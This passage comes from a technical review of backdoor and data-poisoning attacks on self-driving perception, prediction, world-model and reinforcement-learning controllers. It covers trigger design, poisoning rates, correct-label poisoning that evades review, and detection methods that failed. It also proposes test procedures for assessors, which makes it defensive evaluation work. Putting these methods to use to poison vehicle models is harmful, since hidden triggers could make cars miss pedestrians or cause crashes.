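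The third defence was to group similar future paths so that a person could inspect a few from each group. Messaoud and colleagues calculate that inspecting fewer than 200 of 9,041 samples would give a 99% chance of seeing a poisoned one, even at a poisoning rate of 5%. But 90 samples chosen at random would give the same chance (the probability of missing every poisoned sample is 0.95⁹⁰, or about 1%), so grouping saves no inspection at that rate. It might still help if a reviewer recognises a strange manoeuvre more easily when similar ones appear together. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer recognises a poisoned path on sight, and the number to inspect in each group depends on how many of its paths are poisoned, which a real defender wouldn't know.

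### Poisoned traffic data with a plausible road

Inspection is even harder if the attacker also changes the map. In *Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction*, Pourkeshavarz, Sabokrou and Rasouli (2023) gave a car near the self-driving one a false future path, such as a turn towards the self-driving car. They then bent the lanes in the recorded map until the false path followed the road, so a check for cars that leave the road would not detect it.

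They tested two predictors on nuScenes and four on Argoverse, a larger dataset in which the model predicts three seconds ahead. The attacker had the training data but no access to the victim's model. A 5% poisoning rate raised the average error of HiVT, the most accurate of the Argoverse models, from 0.66 metres to 0.75 metres on clean data and 3.67 metres with the trigger. These errors aren't comparable with Autobot's because the datasets, time spans and scoring differ.

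Pourkeshavarz and colleagues count an attack as successful when the trigger raises the error more than one metre above that of a clean model. They chose one metre because a 1.7-metre-wide car in the middle of a 3.7-metre lane has that much room on each side. Measured by average error, between 74% and 91% of attacks succeeded, depending on the models.

The paper describes the attack as unnoticeable, which fits some of the models better than others. MMTransformer, another Argoverse predictor, roughly doubled its error on clean data, from 0.70 metres to between 1.39 and 1.56 metres. A developer who knew what error to expect would surely investigate. The attack is more worrying for HiVT, whose clean error rose by only 9 centimetres in the best case for the attacker.

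The only defence tested limited the influence of unusual examples during training and added some random noise. It reduced the attack's success rate against HiVT from 91.1% to 88.5%, and against MMTransformer from 78.6% to 74.0%.

### A planner that relies on a poisoned world model

Developers have largely moved on from the kinds of lane detectors and predictors studied from 2022 to 2024. They now build end-to-end planners, often around a bird's-eye view assembled from several cameras. Guan and colleagues give UniAD (2023) as an early example and VAD as a successor that represents the scene as lines and points. The older results still show what kinds of trigger a model can learn, but their success rates don't apply to the newer designs. For instance, the newer predictors usually get other cars' movements from the network's own perception, which may blur a trigger that depends on a carefully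 driven manoeuvre.

*BadDreamer*, from June 2026, studies a system closer to current designs. The poisoned world model, VaViM, passes its internal representation of the future to the planner, VaVAM. The attacker can add video to VaViM's training data but can't change the planner or its training trajectories. In the poisoned clips, an oncoming delivery rider dressed in yellow appears in the four input frames but not in the four frames VaViM must predict, so VaViM learns to predict that the rider will disappear.

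The researchers used two test protocols. In the strict one, the rider appears in all four frames that the model receives, as in the poisoned clips. The loose one also includes sequences where the rider appears in only some of the frames. The table compares a clean model with one trained at a poisoning rate of 5%.

| Protocol and model | Rider vanishes from the predicted frames | Planned path continues when the car should yield | Both |
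|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, clean | 18.8% | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| Strict, poisoned | 92.5% | 90.3% | 86.2% |
| Loose, clean | 11.3% | 8.7% | 5.7% |
| Loose, poisoned | 78.4% | 75.3% | 64.8% |

The clean rows matter because even a model without a backdoor loses the rider in almost one case in five. The backdoor activates less reliably in sequences where the rider is only partly visible, so a test with a single image of the rider would understate the problem.

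The number of test sequences behind these percentages is unclear. An appendix lists 28 triggered validation sequences for the 5% setting, but no whole number of sequences out of 28 gives 92.5%.

Objects similar to the trigger also had an effect. A rider in blue clothes produced both failures together in 24.6% of cases, and a yellow bicycle did so in 31.4%, compared with 12.5% for the clean model shown the real trigger. The comparison is rough because there is no clean-model figure for the blue rider or the bicycle. Still, an assessor who guessed only that the trigger involved riders could have seen enough to investigate further.

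Standard quality checks would have favored the poisoned model, which scored slightly better than the clean one on both the realism of its predicted images and the planner's error in normal driving. Checking the training video might have worked better, for instance with software that tracks each road user and flags anyone who vanishes between frames without leaving the picture or passing behind something.

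One illustration's caption describes the backdoored plan as "resulting in a collision", but the researchers state that they did not measure closed-loop collisions. They tested only one system, with one trigger and one camera. Other recent work covers planners that need different tests. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* uses the manoeuvres of several cars as triggers for driving agents trained by reinforcement learning, and planners built on vision-language models can also take in text.

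### How an upstream error reaches the plan

*BadDreamer*'s figures allow a rough estimate of how often an error passes from the world model to the planner. In the strict test of the poisoned model, the rider vanished in 92.5% of cases, and in 86.2% of cases the rider vanished and the plan was also unsafe. So when the world model lost the rider, the plan was unsafe about 93% of the time. The planner's own training was clean, and it had little basis for detecting the error in its input.

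A similar chain can start without a backdoor. In *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024), the attackers use objects to disturb the LiDAR detection of a vehicle, which then misleads the predictor. The resulting collision rate was up to 63%. This is a test-time attack on a clean model, but it shows that errors in detection can survive the predictor and change what the car does. (Backdoors in point-cloud detectors can start the same chain.)

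Some current planners use intermediate outputs to check the plan. In *DiffVLA* (2025), part of the perception system outputs object boxes and map lines, which the planner uses to check whether a path would cause a collision or leave the drivable area. If the perception system misses a rider, a path through that rider would still pass the check, so the assessor needs the true position of every road user from another source, such as the simulator, hand-made labels or a separate sensor.

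The same planner also receives a second, dense description of the scene that has no boxes. A rider missing from the boxes may still be present there, and the reverse is also possible, so correct boxes on the screen don't prove that the planner has the right information. Hiding part of the scene from the planner can help show what it uses. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) did this for another reason, and found that limiting the part of the bird's-eye view that the planner can use improved closed-loop driving, even when the limit was applied only at test time. An assessor could hide the area around a suspect object in the same way. If the plan returns to normal, the object was probably the cause.

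### What to test at each interface

The basic test runs a scene through the suspect model and a clean reference, with and without one change. The assessor records every intermediate output as well as the final path.

| Interface | What to vary | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Camera to lanes or map | Cones, signs and debris in different places and arrangements; dirt on the road and lens; sun, shade, rain and snow | Change in the predicted direction or lane position |
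| Detected vehicles to predicted paths | A neighbour that brakes, speeds up or copies another car, including one behind | Every predicted path, and whether any leaves the road |
| Predicted scene to plan | Riders and pedestrians on a collision course, in different clothes, visible for one frame or several | Whether the road user is still there, and whether the plan yields |
| Plan to driving | The worst cases from the other tests, in closed loop | Distance from the lane, collisions and recovery |

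Ten objects, five positions and four kinds of weather make 200 versions of each scene. Open-loop tests on recorded images need little enough computation for a first pass at that scale, and the assessor can then use a closed-loop simulator to rerun the versions that changed the output most. *FlowAD* (2026) tests its planner in both ways, on nuScenes recordings and on the 220 standard routes of Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark that uses the CARLA simulator. An assessor could add suspect objects and manoeuvres to the same routes.

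If a plan goes wrong, the next step is to replace one intermediate output at a time with the correct one. If the plan becomes safe with the true lanes, the fault lies in lane detection or earlier. If the plan is still wrong when the planner has the true lanes and the true positions and paths of every vehicle, the planner needs examining. This is easy to do in a modular system. In an end-to-end system, the developer may have to provide a way to insert the corrected data, and it is worth arranging this before buying the system.

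The assessor also has to decide how large a change counts as a failure. By Pourkeshavarz and colleagues' reasoning, one metre is a sensible starting point for the car's own path in a normal lane, but there is less room on a narrow street or beside a cyclist. A smaller shift still deserves attention if it appears whenever a particular object is present and the clean reference model shows no similar shift.

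## Checking LiDAR and camera-LiDAR object detection

Many self-driving systems use LiDAR as well as cameras to locate other road users. A backdoor in the LiDAR detector can remove a car from the planner's list of obstacles, and a bag on the car's roof or a sign in its rear window can trigger it. A camera image doesn't fully show how such an object will appear to LiDAR, which also responds to how the object's material reflects infrared light.

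### From laser returns to boxes

A LiDAR sensor sends out laser pulses in many directions and times their echoes. An echo that arrives after time *t* comes from an object at distance *d* = *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light, because the light travels to the object and back. Each echo becomes one point with three coordinates and an intensity value that records how much light came back.

*Towards Backdoor Attacks against LiDAR Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) divides LiDAR object detection into three stages. The detector first arranges the LiDAR points in a regular structure. The detectors VoxelNet and SECOND sort them into small boxes of space, PointPillars sorts them into vertical columns, and PIXOR marks which cells of a grid contain points. A neural network then turns this structure into features, which are numbers that describe local shapes.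 The last stage outputs a box for each detected object, with its position, size and orientation.

An object trigger adds points to the scene, and three of its physical properties affect what the network learns from them.

*A Backdoor Attack against 3D Point Cloud Classifiers* (2021), a study of models that label single objects, found that an attack's success depended mostly on where the trigger's extra points were placed. Their arrangement mainly helped the attack get past anomaly detectors. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues found that position also mattered in driving. A ball at the best position on a car's roof hid 92% of cars from the detector, compared with 74% for a ball at a random position on the roof.

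The second is size and shape, because a larger object returns more points. For an object of width *w* and height *h* that faces the sensor, the number of points is roughly

$$N \approx \frac{w\,h}{d^{2}\,\Delta\alpha\,\Delta\beta}$$

where Δα and Δβ are the horizontal and vertical angles between neighbouring beams, in radians. Suppose these are 0.2° and 0.4°. A sign 30 cm wide and 20 cm high returns about 25 points at 10 metres but only two or three at 30 metres. A small trigger may therefore work only at close range.

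The third is reflectivity. A mirror-like surface returns a strong echo only when the beam hits it almost head-on, whereas a matt surface scatters light in many directions, so some returns from most angles. In *MOBA*, Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues (2025) compared materials at 905 nanometres, the infrared wavelength that most car LiDARs use. They calculated that titanium dioxide, a common white pigment, would give the most dependable echo. Two signs that look alike to a person can therefore differ considerably in the point cloud.

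### Which wrong output is worst for a planner

Attackers have tried to make detectors miss an object's box, shrink it or give it the wrong class. A missing box is usually the worst, because the planner then treats the occupied space as free and may drive into a stopped car.

In *BadFusion*, Chaturvedi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) mainly studied shrunken boxes, and reduced the boxes in their poisoned labels by 75%. If that applies to each dimension, a car 4 metres long and 1.8 metres wide becomes 1 metre long and 45 cm wide. If the box keeps the same centre, the rear bumper appears 1.5 metres farther away than it is, and nearly 70 cm of the car lies outside the box on each side. The planner would still react to the car, but it could stop too late or pass too close.

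A pedestrian mislabelled as a car still occupies space in the plan, so the planner will probably avoid a collision if the pedestrian stands still. The danger is that the trajectory predictor predicts a car's movements and doesn't allow for the pedestrian stepping off the kerb. Parsons and Li (2026), in *MIRAGE*, call making an object disappear a weaker goal than making the detector assign it a chosen wrong class. That may be true for an attacker who wants precise control, but disappearance is generally worse for the people on the road.

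### The published results

The table lists the four main attacks. All of them used KITTI, a public collection of European street scenes, for training. "Accuracy" for the last three is mean average precision, a score out of 100 that falls when a detector misses objects, reports ones that aren't there or places boxes badly.

| Attack | Detectors | Poisoning rate | Attack success | Effect on clean accuracy | Physical test |
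|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roof object (2022) | PIXOR, PointPillars, VoxelNet | 14% | 92%, 83% and 63% of cars missed | Share of cars found falls by 6 to 7 percentage points | Yes, with PIXOR |
| BadFusion (2024) | MVX-Net, Focals Conv-F, EPNet (all use camera and LiDAR) | 15% | 95.3%, 90.5% and 92.4%, for shrunken boxes | 5.1 lower for MVX-Net, 0.3 and 1.3 higher for the others | No |
| MOBA (November 2025) | VoxelNet, SECOND, PointPillars, and MVX-Net with a camera | 15% | 93.9%, 94.0%, 90.2% and 95.9%, for shrunken boxes | About 90 for the LiDAR-only detectors, with no clean detector for comparison | Yes |
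| Mirage (June 2026) | PointPillars, SECOND | 0.5% and 10% | 73% and 47.5% of pedestrians and cyclists reported as cars | 6.1 and 5.3 lower | No |

The success rates aren't comparable between rows, because the attacks pursue different results.

### Large objects on the roof

The attacker in the 2022 study supplies some of the training data and knows the detector's design. They add a roof object to some cars in the point clouds and delete those cars' boxes from the labels, so the detector learns not to detect cars with this object.

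Zhang, Zhu and colleagues then tested PIXOR on a real road scene. They mounted a LiDAR on one car and drove it towards a parked Honda, from 30 metres away to 5 metres. With a cargo bag on the Honda's roof, the detector missed it in 96% of 187 LiDAR frames. With an exercise ball, it missed the Honda in 97% of 130 frames. The attack also worked on a moving car, and the detector still found another car that drove past.

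These are strong results for a physical test, but frames from the same drive resemble one another, so the 187 frames amount to far fewer than 187 independent trials. The study also doesn't report how a clean detector performs on a car with the same bag. The bag is over a metre long and changes the car's outline, so a clean detector might also miss the car in some frames.

An assessor doesn't have to guess the exact trigger object. Replacing the cargo bag with a suitcase or a 40 cm cardboard box still hid the car in 76% of frames. In simulation, moving the trigger by up to 30 cm made little difference. A detector that had learned an 80 cm ball as its trigger responded to a cylinder of similar size in 89% of cases and to a 40 cm cube in 52%. The results suggest that size matters more than shape, so it makes sense to start with large objects. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues present the difference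 as an effect of shape, but the cube was also much smaller than the ball. Detectors that had learned the cube missed 91% of cars with the large ball and only 68% of cars with the cube itself.

### Smaller triggers and the gap between simulation and road

A bag on the roof is conspicuous, so later researchers looked for smaller triggers. MOBA uses a "Baby on Board" sign, about the size of a sheet of paper, in the rear window. The window itself returns few points, so the sign stands out in the point cloud.

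The poisoned training data contained only simulated signs, so the simulation had to match what a real sensor would record. Chaturvedi and colleagues calculated the sign's intensity from a model of how rough surfaces reflect light, averaged over all viewing angles because the recordings don't give the angle. They also put fewer points on more distant signs. They tested the trained detectors on about 500 camera and LiDAR recordings of a real car with real signs.

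The simulation seems to help. Without the intensity model, success on SECOND fell from 94% to 57%, and without the distance adjustment it fell to 80%. But MOBA's claimed lead of 41 percentage points over earlier attacks needs careful interpretation, because Chaturvedi and colleagues gave those attacks the same small sign to compare them fairly. The 2022 attack scored between 34% and 43% with that sign, but it had scored 96% with a large bag in its own road test. So the gap between simulation and road is mainly a problem for small triggers.

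MOBA's evidence on materials is mixed:

| Sign | Attack success on MVX-Net |
|---|---|
| Titanium dioxide | 95.9% |
| Copper | 78.4% |
| Paper signs of similar appearance | 46% to 51% |
| Aluminium | 37.3% |

The calculation ranked aluminium second and paper last, but aluminium did worse than paper on the real car. An assessor should therefore test real materials rather than rely on a reflectance formula to choose them. The study did not test a clean detector on the signs, so it is unclear whether the paper signs partly activated the backdoor or whether the detector would have shrunk about half the boxes even without one.

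MOBA may have used few test cases. Many of its percentages match whole numbers out of 49 (95.91% is 47 out of 49, and 91.83% is 45 out of 49), which suggests that each is based on about 49 cars. If so, the difference between the full intensity model and random intensities, which scored 91.83%, is two cars.

### Why correct labels defeat a review

In the simplest version of the 2022 attack, a reviewer can see that a poisoned frame has an obvious car without a box. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues therefore made a second version that keeps every real car's box. It adds fake clusters of points that don't look like cars but produce similar features to cars in the network, and attaches the trigger to those. A reviewer who doesn't recognise a cluster as a vehicle has no reason to expect a box there. They asked 50 people to mark all the vehicles in 50 frames, and the participants recognised the fake ones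 only 13.5% of the time.

Mirage goes further and changes no labels. The attacker puts the trigger on cars that are correctly labeled "car", and the detector learns to treat the trigger as a sign of a car. When the trigger later appears on a pedestrian or cyclist, the detector may report a car there. Reviewing the labels wouldn't catch this, even with more reviewers, because every box fits its object and has the right class.

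Parsons and Li needed to poison only 16 of 3,260 training frames. They designed the cluster on their own detector, a different type from the victim, to look as much like a car as possible to the network. On PointPillars, 73% of triggered pedestrians and cyclists were misclassified as cars and another 26% went undetected.

A random cluster of points disrupted detection in 100% of cases, against 99% for a designed cluster of the same size. The designed cluster made detectors assign the wrong class more often (73% against 42%) and miss the object less often. Parsons and Li tested both clusters only on poisoned detectors. Their main trigger is a ball of points 2 metres across that completely surrounds a pedestrian, so it might confuse any detector, poisoned or not.

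Trigger size is also a problem for a real attack, because the misclassification rate stayed low for triggers up to 1.8 metres across. Parsons and Li designed a physical trigger about 40 cm wide, but its purpose is to make objects disappear from detection. They haven't built it, and all their results come from adding points to recordings.

A careful buyer would also worry about the drop of 6.1 in clean accuracy. Parsons and Li attribute it to the extra training rather than the poison, because a detector with random clusters lost 7.7. But that detector was poisoned too. Extra training on clean data alone would have shown whether the training or the poison caused the drop.

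Reviewers can still look for correct-label poisoning by examining the points as well as the labels. Mirage inserts nearly the same cluster each time, so a search for repeated clusters might find it. Counting points could also help. The inserted ball has 1,000 points, but only about 320 beams from the example sensor above would hit a ball of that size 20 metres away. Each beam normally returns one point, so the other points could not be real. Neither check would catch an attacker who put a real object on real cars and let the sensor record it. Searching for unusually bright points is less promising because, as Parsons and Li note, ordinary road signs also produce them.

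### Does adding a camera protect the detector?

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues suggested combining LiDAR with cameras or radar as a defence. This is plausible because a bag on a car's roof doesn't hide the car from a camera, and a sticker doesn't remove any laser points. Whether it works depends on how the system combines the sensors.

The detectors that BadFusion attacks combine LiDAR and camera data in a single network. The software projects each LiDAR point onto the camera image and attaches the image features at that position to the point. Most pixels have no LiDAR point, so the network never uses them, and the pixels it does use change from frame to frame. This gives some accidental protection against image triggers. On Focals Conv-F, three earlier image triggers succeeded only 5% to 8% of the time. On MVX-Net, they made the detector shrink boxes whether or not the trigger was there, and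 clean accuracy fell from 94 to between 19 and 65, which any buyer would notice.

The protection is weaker in EPNet, which also blends in the features of neighbouring pixels. Pixels without a LiDAR point can therefore still have an effect, and two of the three earlier triggers succeeded more than 90% of the time.

Chaturvedi and colleagues then designed a trigger for this projection, a single-colour patch on the part of the car where the laser points are densest. It succeeded more than 90% of the time on all three detectors without changing the LiDAR data. On MVX-Net, mean average precision for triggered cars fell to about 3. Adding noise to the images, compressing them, or retraining the network with a strong penalty on large weights still left the success rate above 93%.

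The BadFusion paper tested its attack only on images with a pasted patch, and only on cars that a clean detector finds easily. The patch was 15 by 15 pixels at every distance, whereas a real sticker covers fewer pixels as the car gets farther away. A patch of 10 by 10 pixels still succeeded 90% of the time, so the attack tolerates some change in size, but nobody has shown that it works with a sticker on a road. MOBA lists a BadFusion result of 63% on physical data, but that version used a LiDAR trigger, so it doesn't test the camera attack.

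MOBA's poisoned training examples pair a triggered LiDAR point cloud with an unaltered camera image. The clear image of the car in each example didn't prevent MVX-Net, a camera-LiDAR detector, from learning the wrong answer. On real recordings, it shrank the car's bounding box in 95.9% of cases, slightly more than any of the LiDAR-only detectors did.

One result favours the camera. The attack made the car disappear in 58% of cases on MVX-Net, compared with 95% on the LiDAR-only VoxelNet. The detectors differ in other ways, so the camera may not be the reason. The camera also may not help the planner much. Mean average precision on the triggered cars still fell by 99.8%, so nearly all the remaining boxes were wrong.

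These results make sense because one training loss covers both sensors, and nothing in it requires them to agree. If the poisoned labels mark a car with a certain sign as small, the network learns to predict a small car whatever the other sensor shows. A second sensor is a better safeguard when it has its own detector, trained on separate data, and another component compares the two detectors' results.

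An assessor can test whether a camera-LiDAR network uses one sensor to check the other by recording a scene twice, with and without a suspect object, and swapping one sensor's data between the recordings. If the network misses a car when the object appears only in the camera image, even though the LiDAR data still shows the car normally, it isn't using the LiDAR to check the camera.

### A checking procedure

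1. Ask the supplier how the detector combines its sensors, where the training point clouds came from, and whether anyone reviewed the points as well as the labels.
2. Park a car in a test area and attach ordinary objects to it. Put bags, boxes and balls on the roof, and signs in the rear window made of matt white paint, copper, aluminium and paper. Also put coloured stickers on the bodywork. Give pedestrians and cyclists bulky things to carry.
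3. Drive towards each arrangement from several directions, at distances from about 5 metres to the limit of the detector's range, and repeat the drives without the object.
4. Run the recordings through the suspect detector and a clean reference detector, and record whether each box is present, its size, its class and its confidence score.
5. Compare every box with a geometric check on the raw points.

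The geometric check doesn't need a trained model. A program removes the points on the road surface and groups the remaining points that are close together. If a group of reasonable size in the car's path has no box around it, the detector has missed something solid. LiDAR records only the sides of an object that face the sensor, so a correct box is often larger than its group of points. A box that is clearly smaller than the group is suspicious.

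This check should work against the attacks above because their triggers don't remove the car's own points. At 10 metres, the example sensor would get about 1,100 points from the back of a car 1.8 metres wide and 1.5 metres high, with or without a sign in the window. The BadFusion, MOBA and Mirage studies did not test such a check, so its success rate against those attacks is unknown. Bushes, spray and steep roads will cause false alarms, which a person can sort out afterwards in a recorded test. The check can't distinguish a pedestrian from a post, so it finds missing and shrunken boxes but not wrong classes. To find wrong classes, the assessor has to compare the detector's output with what was actually there.

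Each arrangement of object, position and direction should count as one trial, however many frames it produces. Sixty independent trials without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 5%, and that limit applies only to triggers similar to the tested objects.

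## Checking reinforcement-learning controllers for vehicles and traffic flow

A controller that receives correct measurements of every car around it can still do the wrong thing, because the backdoor may be in the policy that turns those measurements into steering or speed changes. Many such policies are trained with reinforcement learning, which adjusts them to earn as much long-term reward as possible. An attacker who supplies the simulator, or who can change the rewards or the recorded actions, can therefore teach the policy a second behaviour.

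### One automated car on a ring road

When drivers circle a track at the same speed, small differences between them grow until the cars bunch up, stop and start again, although nothing is blocking the road. A later experiment showed that one automated car can smooth out these stop-and-go waves by adjusting its own speed. In *Stop-and-Go*, Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2020) planted a backdoor in a learned controller for such a car. Other researchers had already put backdoors in game-playing policies, but as far as Wang and colleagues knew, this was the first in traffic control.

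Their ring is 230 metres long, with one lane and 21 vehicles, and exists only in SUMO, a traffic simulator. The controller receives the position and speed of its own car and of the car ahead, and sets its own acceleration. The reward at each step is

$$r=\frac{\big[v^{*}-\mathrm{rms}(v^{*}-v_i)\big]^{+}}{v^{*}}+\frac{\big[\delta-\mathrm{rms}(\Delta v_i)\big]^{+}}{\delta}$$

where *v*ᵢ is the speed of car *i*, Δ*v*ᵢ is its change since the last step, *v*\* is the speed limit and δ is the largest change possible in one step. The root mean square (rms) runs over all the cars, and the plus sign means that a negative value counts as zero. The left-hand term is highest when every car drives at the speed limit, and the right-hand term when no car changes speed. After 100 seconds of waves, Wang and colleagues switched on the clean controller, and within about 50 seconds all the cars were driving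 at about 3.8 metres per second, evenly spaced.

### Speeds and gaps as the trigger

The trigger is a combination of the automated car's speed, the speed of the car ahead and the distance between them. Wang and colleagues kept only combinations that real traffic could produce, excluding speeds above what cars reach on an open road and gaps too short to be possible. They also measured how far each trigger lay from the middle of the genuine data, using a distance that accounts for how speeds and gaps vary together. About 99% of genuine data lay within a distance of 27.0. The trigger that causes congestion was at 15.5 and the one that causes a crash was at 8.8, so a search for outliers would miss both.

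The attacker in this study has a high level of access because they supply the finished model. The poisoned data contained 800 trigger examples and 80,000 genuine ones, a poisoning rate of about 1%. The table compares how the clean and backdoored controllers behaved in the same traffic.

| Attack | Car's speed | Leader's speed | Distance | Clean controller | Backdoored controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
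| Congestion, one lane | 3.99 m/s | 3.64 m/s | 13.45 m | Speeds up at 0.18 m/s² | Brakes at 2.1 m/s² |
| Crash, one lane | 3.99 m/s | 2.23 m/s | 2.17 m | Brakes at 2.98 m/s² | Speeds up at 0.78 m/s² |
| Crash, two lanes | 3.80 m/s | 1.81 m/s | 2.08 m | Brakes at 0.98 m/s² | Speeds up at 0.09 m/s² |

In the congestion attack, when the leader slows slightly, the automated car brakes hard. The human drivers behind react late and have to brake even harder. Five seconds later a second trigger makes the automated car speed up again, and after about another 20 seconds the stop-and-go waves are back, with some cars at a standstill. The waves move away from the car that started them, which makes the cause difficult to trace. Wang and colleagues tried this attack only on the single-lane ring.

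The crash is called an insurance attack because the driver behind is usually liable for a rear-end collision, so the attacker in front can claim compensation. The attacker slows down, the automated car speeds up, and they collide one second later. On the single lane, this worked from all 20 random starting positions, which is also consistent with a true success rate of about 86%. The two-lane ring had 21 vehicles in each lane and a controller that could also change lanes. The evidence for that setup comes from a single run, in which the crash blocked one lane and set off traffic waves in the other.

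The two-lane crash is harder to recognise because the car hardly accelerated. It was closing a gap of 2.08 metres at 2 metres per second, so failing to brake was enough to cause the crash. An assessor who looks for violent commands would miss this, and needs to know what the controller should have done.

Without the trigger, the backdoored controller earned an average total reward of 468.2, against 469.2 for the clean one. The tests covered 400 seconds from each of three starting times, or 20 minutes of driving, so they provide little evidence of how often normal traffic sets off the trigger by accident. Wang and colleagues don't report that rate.

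None of the defences tested worked. Penalising large weights during training, in case the backdoor depended on overfitting, didn't prevent the crash. The other two methods look for poisoned examples in the network's internal activity. *Spectral signatures* looks for a direction that separates poisoned examples from genuine ones, but the trigger examples lay among the genuine ones. *Activation clustering* splits the examples into two groups and scores how cleanly they divide, and it gave nearly the same score to the poisoned data (0.75) and the genuine data (0.74).

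### Why one frame shows nothing

A single frame from the insurance attack contains the whole trigger, but a reviewer would see only a car close behind a slower one, as in any traffic jam. Other attackers spread the trigger over time, so no single frame contains it.

Yu and Liu (2022), in *Don't Watch Me*, used one car's manoeuvre as the trigger. In one version, the attacker's car pulls into the automated car's lane, holds its speed for a moment, then moves back out and slows. Each frame shows a car in a lane at a legal speed and could come from ordinary driving, so only the order and timing of the movements are unusual.

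The simulated tests covered a highway, a two-way road and a roundabout, and an attack counted as successful if the car crashed within a set time after the trigger manoeuvre. The policy with both a memory of earlier observations and an attention mechanism (which gives more weight to the cars that matter most) crashed in 98.5% to 100% of cases. The policy with memory alone crashed in 33% to 79%, and the one with attention alone in 0% to 31%. The 31% came from the roundabout, where that policy crashed in 36% of runs even without a trigger, so the manoeuvre may have had no effect on it.

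Yu and Liu ran the same two detection methods on 24,000 samples, of which 494 were poisoned, and neither method separated the poisoned samples from the clean ones. They attribute this to the methods judging one sample at a time, while the trigger and the harmful actions extend over several. A reviewer of recorded data should therefore examine whole sequences, including what the automated car does after each manoeuvre.

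### Several cars and a formal description

*Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* uses two cars instead of one. The agents it attacks are trained by offline reinforcement learning, which uses a fixed set of recorded drives rather than trial and error. The attacker, who works for a firm that annotates the recordings, can change the recorded actions and rewards but doesn't know which training method the developer will use.

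The researchers specified the manoeuvre in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must be true during a period of time. Its statements here say that a car must reach a region of the road, avoid it or stay in it. Two cars passing the victim together can be written as

$$\Phi=\mathbf{F}_{[s,e]}\,(\text{car 1 in } R_1)\;\wedge\;\mathbf{F}_{[s,e]}\,(\text{car 2 in } R_2)$$

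where **F** means "at some moment between times *s* and *e*", ∧ means "and", and *R*₁ and *R*₂ are patches of road ahead of the victim on either side. A program scores each simulated drive against the formula. The score is positive if the drive matches and negative if it doesn't, and it shows how close the match is. The researchers could therefore generate many natural-looking versions of the manoeuvre without plotting each car's path by hand.

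They also needed the score to prevent accidental activation. Agents trained only on the trigger also reacted to similar traffic, such as one car passing instead of two. The researchers therefore added near-misses, drives that score clearly below a match and in which the victim drives correctly. This reduced the agents' failure rate in similar but harmless traffic from 78–100% of runs to 0–13%.

All the tests ran in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, on three maps of increasing difficulty. The researchers used three trigger manoeuvres, and the attacker's chosen action was a sudden left turn or sudden braking. They counted a run as a failure when the car didn't reach its destination, so the figures below include cars that merely stopped. Each cell gives the poisoned agent's failure rate without the trigger and then with it, over 100 runs, at a poisoning rate of 10%.

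| Agent | How it learns | Easy map | Medium map | Hard map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | Copies the recorded actions | 33%, 90% | 45%, 71% | 35%, 31% |
| BCQ | Seeks reward but stays close to recorded actions | 0%, 69% | 28%, 83% | 37%, 78% |
| COptiDICE | Gives more weight to recorded behaviour that earns more | 0%, 100% | 15%, 100% | 33%, 100% |
| BC-safe | Copies only the drives recorded as safe | 35%, 92% | 48%, 73% | 36%, 71% |
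| CDT | Uses a transformer network trained to respect safety limits | 15%, 73% | 32%, 69% | 34%, 65% |

The attack worked on every agent except BC on the hard map, where the trigger made no difference. The medium and hard labels seem to be swapped between the paper's tables, so comparisons between those two maps are unreliable. Training on safe drives gave BC-safe little protection because the poisoned drives had low recorded costs and passed the safety filter.

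In some cases, a buyer could have detected the poisoning by comparing the agent with a clean one. On the hard map, the poisoned BCQ agent failed in 37% of runs without any trigger, while a clean one never failed. On the easy map, poisoning cut BC's average reward from 211 to 95.

The trigger was also less exact than the formula suggests. The researchers wanted it to work only when the two cars passed at 60 miles per hour, but it worked at speeds from 25 to 80, and adding near-misses at other speeds didn't help. One possible reason is that the agents receive the distances to surrounding cars but not those cars' speeds. If an agent also has no memory, it can react only to where the two cars are at a given moment. Because the trigger works across such a wide range, an assessor doesn't need to guess the right speed.

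Weather changes did little to stop the trigger, whereas the traffic cones failed in sunlight. COptiDICE still failed in 89% of runs in simulated fog and in all runs in rain, though the fog removed only 5% of the LiDAR points and the rain only made the road slippery. Smoothing the recorded actions before training cut the rate of failures caused by sudden braking from 100% to between 21% and 31%, but the left turn still caused a failure every time. Limiting the influence of unusual examples and adding noise during training did not change the failure rate.

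### When ordinary traffic sets off the trigger

Other drivers may produce a traffic trigger without knowing it, so nobody has to place one on the road. The researchers looked for their three manoeuvres in NGSIM, a collection of vehicle movements recorded on American roads in 2005 and 2006. Two cars passing another together made up 0.13% of passing events, and the rarest manoeuvre, one car braking while another overtakes, made up 0.065%. They describe this as uncommon.

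The two-car manoeuvre used as the trigger may not be rare enough. At 0.13%, it happens about once in 770 passes. If ten cars an hour pass an automated car, each automated car would meet it about once every 77 hours, and a fleet of 1,000 would meet it about 13 times an hour. This estimate is rough, because the search of the NGSIM traffic data used a simplified version of the trigger and the roads may not be typical.

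A trigger that occurs often in normal driving is risky for the attacker, because a developer who runs enough test hours will see sudden left turns and may find the cause. A rarer trigger lowers that risk but works less well. The two-car pass made COptiDICE fail in every run on all three maps, while the braking manoeuvre made it fail in 56% to 90% of runs.

A backdoor triggered by surrounding traffic is a hazard even if the attacker is no longer active, because the car can crash when two strangers happen to drive past it. An assessor who finds that a car swerves in such traffic doesn't need to prove sabotage before rejecting it.

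### Platoons and traffic signals

A limited search of preprints found no backdoor studies of platooning (cars driving close together under automatic control), cooperative cruise control (cars that also share their speeds by radio) or traffic signals. The search didn't cover connected vehicles separately, so it may have missed relevant work.

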